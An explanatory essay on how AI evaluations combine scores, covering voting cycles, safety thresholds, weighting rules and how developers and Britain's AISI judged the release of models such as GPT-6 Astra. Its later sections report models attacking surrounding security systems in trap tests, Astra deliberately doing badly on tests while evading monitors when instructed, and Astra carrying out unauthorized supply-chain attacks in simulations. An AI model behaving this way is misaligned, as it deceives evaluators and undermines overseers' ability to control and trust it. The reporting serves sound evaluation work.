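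A majority vote between each pair of models would avoid this, but it can fail to produce a winner. J beats K on six of the nine tasks, K beats L on seven, and L beats J on five, so every model loses to one of the others.

Both problems occur in real results. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) treated metrics as voters and examined HELM's results on the 57 subjects of the knowledge test MMLU. In formal logic, GPT-4 was the most accurate of three models, Qwen1.5 was the fastest, and GPT-3.5 gave the shortest answers. By majority vote, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, which beat GPT-3.5, which beat GPT-4. They found at least one such cycle in 51 subjects. In 44 subjects, adding another model to the comparison could reverse the order of two others.

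These counts come from a deliberate search for inconsistent rankings. Across all the combinations of models and metrics that Gordienko and colleagues tested, a majority vote gave a consistent ranking about 94% of the time. The figure was 81% with one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics, which tend to favor different models. Most of the combinations included only a few models, and larger groups were less likely to have the structures that guarantee a consistent ranking.

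A decision may not require a complete ranking. On 80 datasets from OpenML, a platform for comparing machine learning methods, the majority vote gave a consistent ranking in 40 cases. In another 21, one option beat every other, although the rest of the order was circular. In 18 of the remaining 19, every option on a shortlist beat every option outside it. Arrow's theorem rules out a method that always works, but in many cases the measurements can still be used to choose an option or narrow the choice.

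Rankings also discard the size of each difference. Usefulness and robustness both rank A above B above C, and safety reverses the order, so A wins the majority vote two to one. A would win by the same vote even if its safety score were 0.01.

### Why varied tests give unstable rankings

Zhang and Hardt also found a trade-off between diversity and stability across seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine rankings. This trade-off is a pattern in data, unlike Arrow's theorem, which is proved mathematically. They measured diversity as 1 minus Kendall's W, the measure of agreement between rankings, so diversity was higher when tasks ranked the models more differently.

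For benchmarks that average scores, the researchers tested stability by replacing some of the correct answers with random ones. This brings the models' scores on a task closer together but should leave their order unchanged. They then looked for the mixture of noise that changed the overall ranking most. On SuperGLUE, a set of similar language tasks, diversity was 0.13 and noise could reverse the order of 12% of model pairs. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, whose tasks range from mathematics to common sense, diversity was 0.82 and noise could reverse 54%. Across the benchmarks that average scores, the correlation between diversity and sensitivity to noise was 0.96. For benchmarks that combine rankings, which the researchers tested by adding weaker models instead of noise, the correlation between diversity and sensitivity was 0.61.

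The noise test is harsh, since it could leave as little as 1% of a task's answers intact. Noise that brings the scores on a task closer together affects an average in the same way as giving the task less weight, so the result for averages largely means that weights matter more when tests disagree. But even noise that left at least half of the answers on every task intact could reverse 13% of the pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard.

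Safety tests often rank models differently, so a combined safety ranking is likely to depend heavily on how the tests are weighted. An evaluator could make the combined ranking more stable by dropping the tests whose results differ from the rest, but would lose the information those tests add.

### Setting a minimum

A gate avoids some of these trade-offs by setting a minimum score on one measure that high scores on others can't make up for. A safety minimum of 0.60 rules out A, and B has the better average of the remaining two. A minimum of 0.65 leaves only C. Because the threshold is explicit, other people can see and dispute the judgment about safety behind it.

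A hard threshold needs to allow for measurement error. If B's safety score of 0.62 comes from 200 items, its standard error is about 0.034, so B's true score could easily be below 0.60. Reynolds's law firm allows for this by using three verdicts: supported, unresolved and rejected. Before seeing any results, it sets a rule that at most 3% of final memos may have serious defects. In the invented data, one kind of request produces one defect in 200 memos. The upper 95% bound on the defect rate is 2.35%, so the claim that the rate is within the limit is supported. When irrelevant cases are added to the search results, there are two defects and the bound is 3.11%, so the claim is unresolved. Another kind of request produces 18 defects, and the claim is rejected.

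Gates can also treat all violations alike. The six-condition gate for customer service agents, for example, treats an incomplete answer the same as an overcharge. The law firm's rule distinguishes between violations. One untraceable citation is enough for rejection, while other defects fall under the 3% tolerance. Somebody then has to decide which violations belong in which group. Even if 200 memos contain no untraceable citations, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

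A gate also gives no credit for exceeding the minimum. Under a threshold of 0.60, a developer has no reason to raise a system's safety score from 0.61 to 0.90 unless the score also affects the choice among systems that pass.

### Keeping safety out of the average

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average could hide a rare disaster. They treat any decline in safety as a separate hard constraint, and calculate safety with a standard formula for risk:

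safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

An agent with violations in 10% of its tasks and an average severity of 0.35 scores 1 − 0.10 × 0.35, or 0.965. Another agent has violations in only 1% of its tasks, but every violation has the maximum severity of 1. It scores 0.99, so it looks safer than the first.

That order may be right if the worst violation is a wrong refund, but not if it is the loss of a company's entire database. The formula averages over tasks, so it can hide a rare disaster much as the overall score would have. Since the worst violation counts only four times as much as a minor one, a company with more to lose would need a wider severity scale or a separate limit on the worst violations. Treating every decline as a breach is also too strict if taken literally, because a fall from 0.990 to 0.989 could be chance.

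### Publishing the rule

Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, accept that evaluators will combine scores and want them to state how. They describe a family of rules that sort a system's scores from best to worst and weight them by position. Equal weights give the arithmetic mean, and putting all the weight on the last position gives the minimum. Safety is the lowest score, or tied for lowest, for each of A, B and C, so moving weight towards the lowest score changes the winner from A to B to C at the same points as before.

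Proponents of using the minimum, or lowest score, prefer it when one failure undermines everything else. A fluent answer, for example, isn't much use if it is false. Critics object that the minimum is too harsh on a system that does well on nine measures out of ten. Proponents reply that evaluators can choose a rule between the mean and the minimum, provided they state which rule they used.

Ranking models by their mean score can give very different results from ranking them by their minimum score. Among 54 models on ten HELM Lite tests, the five with the best mean and the five with the best minimum had no model in common. This is partly because the tests' scores are not on comparable scales. The lowest scores tended to come from the harder tests, including a translation test scored by word overlap with a reference text, on which even good translations score far below 1. The minimum can therefore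 rank models mainly by translation. On five other tests, four of the top five models were the same under both rules.

A published rule is also easier to exploit. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many tasks a developer would have to train on to put its model at the top, assuming that training on a task makes the model the best at it. On a leaderboard with 24 tasks and 4,507 models, the typical model needed 13 tasks under the arithmetic mean, 12 under a pairwise majority vote, and 22 under mean win rate. Mean win rate is therefore the hardest of these rules to exploit in this way, but adding M put K ahead of J under that rule, so an evaluator has to decide which weakness is worse.

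### Removing the options that are clearly worse

A buyer can discard a system without choosing any weights if another system is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The systems that remain are called Pareto-optimal. This test doesn't rule out A, B or C, because none of them matches or beats another on every measure.

The method becomes less useful as measures are added. If the scores of 20 systems were random and unrelated, on average about four systems would remain with two measures, seven with three and eleven with four. Real scores are usually correlated, so fewer would remain, but a profile with twelve measures could still leave a buyer with most of the original list. A tiny advantage on one measure can also keep a system on the list that nobody would choose, such as one that is slightly more robust than its rivals but far worse at everything else.

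This approach works best for comparing a new version with an old one. If the new version gives fewer harmful answers and fewer needless refusals, it is better on those two measures, whatever their relative importance.

### Letting users set the weights

Users could also choose their own weights. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) proposed using methods from voting theory to rank systems according to the end user's preferences. A programmer and a hospital could then get different rankings from the same results.

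Equal weights are often the default, but they are still a choice. An earlier paper, *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025), criticizes a proposed test of general intelligence that gave each of ten abilities a weight of 10%. Under that test, a system that could not store new memories, and so could never learn from experience, would lose no more than one that was extremely slow. The paper suggests weights ranging from 14% for reasoning to 6% for speed, based partly on research on people. It recommends publishing the resulting score beside the equal-weight score, with a range showing how much the new score depends on the weights.

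Most buyers don't know in advance what weights they want, and a weight means little without the range of the scores. A weight of one third on safety put A first on the original scale and last on the stretched one. The person at risk may also be someone other than the user. A company could give safety a weight of zero and leave its customers to bear the consequences, which is a good reason to combine user weights with a minimum that users can't change.

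### How developers decide on a release

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows how a developer uses such evidence. The company's Preparedness Framework, which sets out when a model needs stronger safeguards, defines a "Critical" level of hacking ability in words. A model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal.

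OpenAI tightened its controls once preliminary results were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes what followed. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the test had leaked into the training data. It built a new version from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and during that test Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and operating system, where it again discovered unknown flaws and turned them into working attacks.

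The perfect score was therefore one piece of evidence among several. The experts' findings matched the threshold's wording more directly than the score did, because ExploitBench starts from flaws that are already known.

OpenAI also had to judge whether its safeguards reduced the risk enough. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI set traps to see whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their task. Without its normal safeguards, Sol tried in 56% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but it gives no pass mark for either test, so outsiders can't check that judgment against a number.

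A profile is especially useful for deciding how to release a model, because it can show which uses to restrict. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, then limited access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities. Anthropic says it offers Claude Fable 5.1 to everyone, with safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, and offers the same model to vetted users under the name Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards.

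OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of Astra's release, lists seven main findings. Six concern Astra's hacking ability, stronger protections or improved behaviour. The other is a clear deterioration in how easily Astra's written reasoning can be monitored. When researchers instructed Astra to evade their monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught. OpenAI gave reasons for releasing it, including that Astra violated restrictions less often than Sol and that new monitoring would check its actions, but gave no formula for weighing these against the deterioration.

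Defenders of the single score object to this kind of hidden weighing, but readers can at least see what OpenAI weighed and disagree with its judgment. A single alignment score could have risen despite the decline in monitoring, and readers would not have seen that decline.

### What a government evaluator reports

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports several results separately, even for one test. In 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The model completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The share of completed attacks shows whether a model can finish the attack, and the average number of steps also reflects progress in attempts that fell short. AISI also plots progress against the number of tokens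 used, so readers can see how much using more tokens helps.

An outside evaluator can also reach a less favorable conclusion than the developer. OpenAI had called Astra better aligned than its predecessor. On September 28, 25 days after the release, AISI reported that Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks tamper with software that others rely on. Both findings could be right, because they come from different tests. A buyer who read only OpenAI's general statement would not have known about this exception, and AISI published its finding too late to affect the original release.

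Single scores still have a role. AISI uses a time horizon to track progress on hacking tasks. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that this horizon was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its earlier estimate of eight months. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it showed one overall measure of misaligned behaviour and left the detailed tests to a longer document. In the published account of the Astra decision, scores helped show where to look more closely, but no single score settled whether to release the model, though the private deliberations may have been different.

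### What richer evaluation costs

Repeated tests can multiply the cost of an evaluation. A pass rate needs one run per task. A reliability profile needs twelve if it includes five ordinary runs, five with reworded versions of the task, one with failing tools and one with changed data formats. For the 191 tasks that Rabanser and colleagues used, that would be 2,292 runs per model instead of 191.

Long tasks are expensive even without such variations. AISI gave some models ten attempts at The Last Ones with up to 100 million tokens each, and allowed one model up to a billion tokens on one task. Human labour can cost more than computing. The law firm's plan calls for two drafts for each of 400 requests, so lawyers would have to review 800 memos. At 15 minutes each, that would take 200 hours, not counting the time experts need to prepare the reference answers and score the results.

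Rare failures take the most testing to rule out. To show with 95% confidence that a serious failure happens less than once in 1,000 runs, an evaluator needs about 3,000 runs with no such failure. To show that it happens less than once in 10,000 runs, the evaluator needs about 30,000.

Evaluators can save money by stopping a test once the answer is clear. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that continues testing where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimate is precise or stable enough. If the safety minimum is 0.60, about 25 items would usually be enough to reject A, which scores 0.40. Confirming that B, which scores 0.62, is above the minimum would take about 1,600 items.
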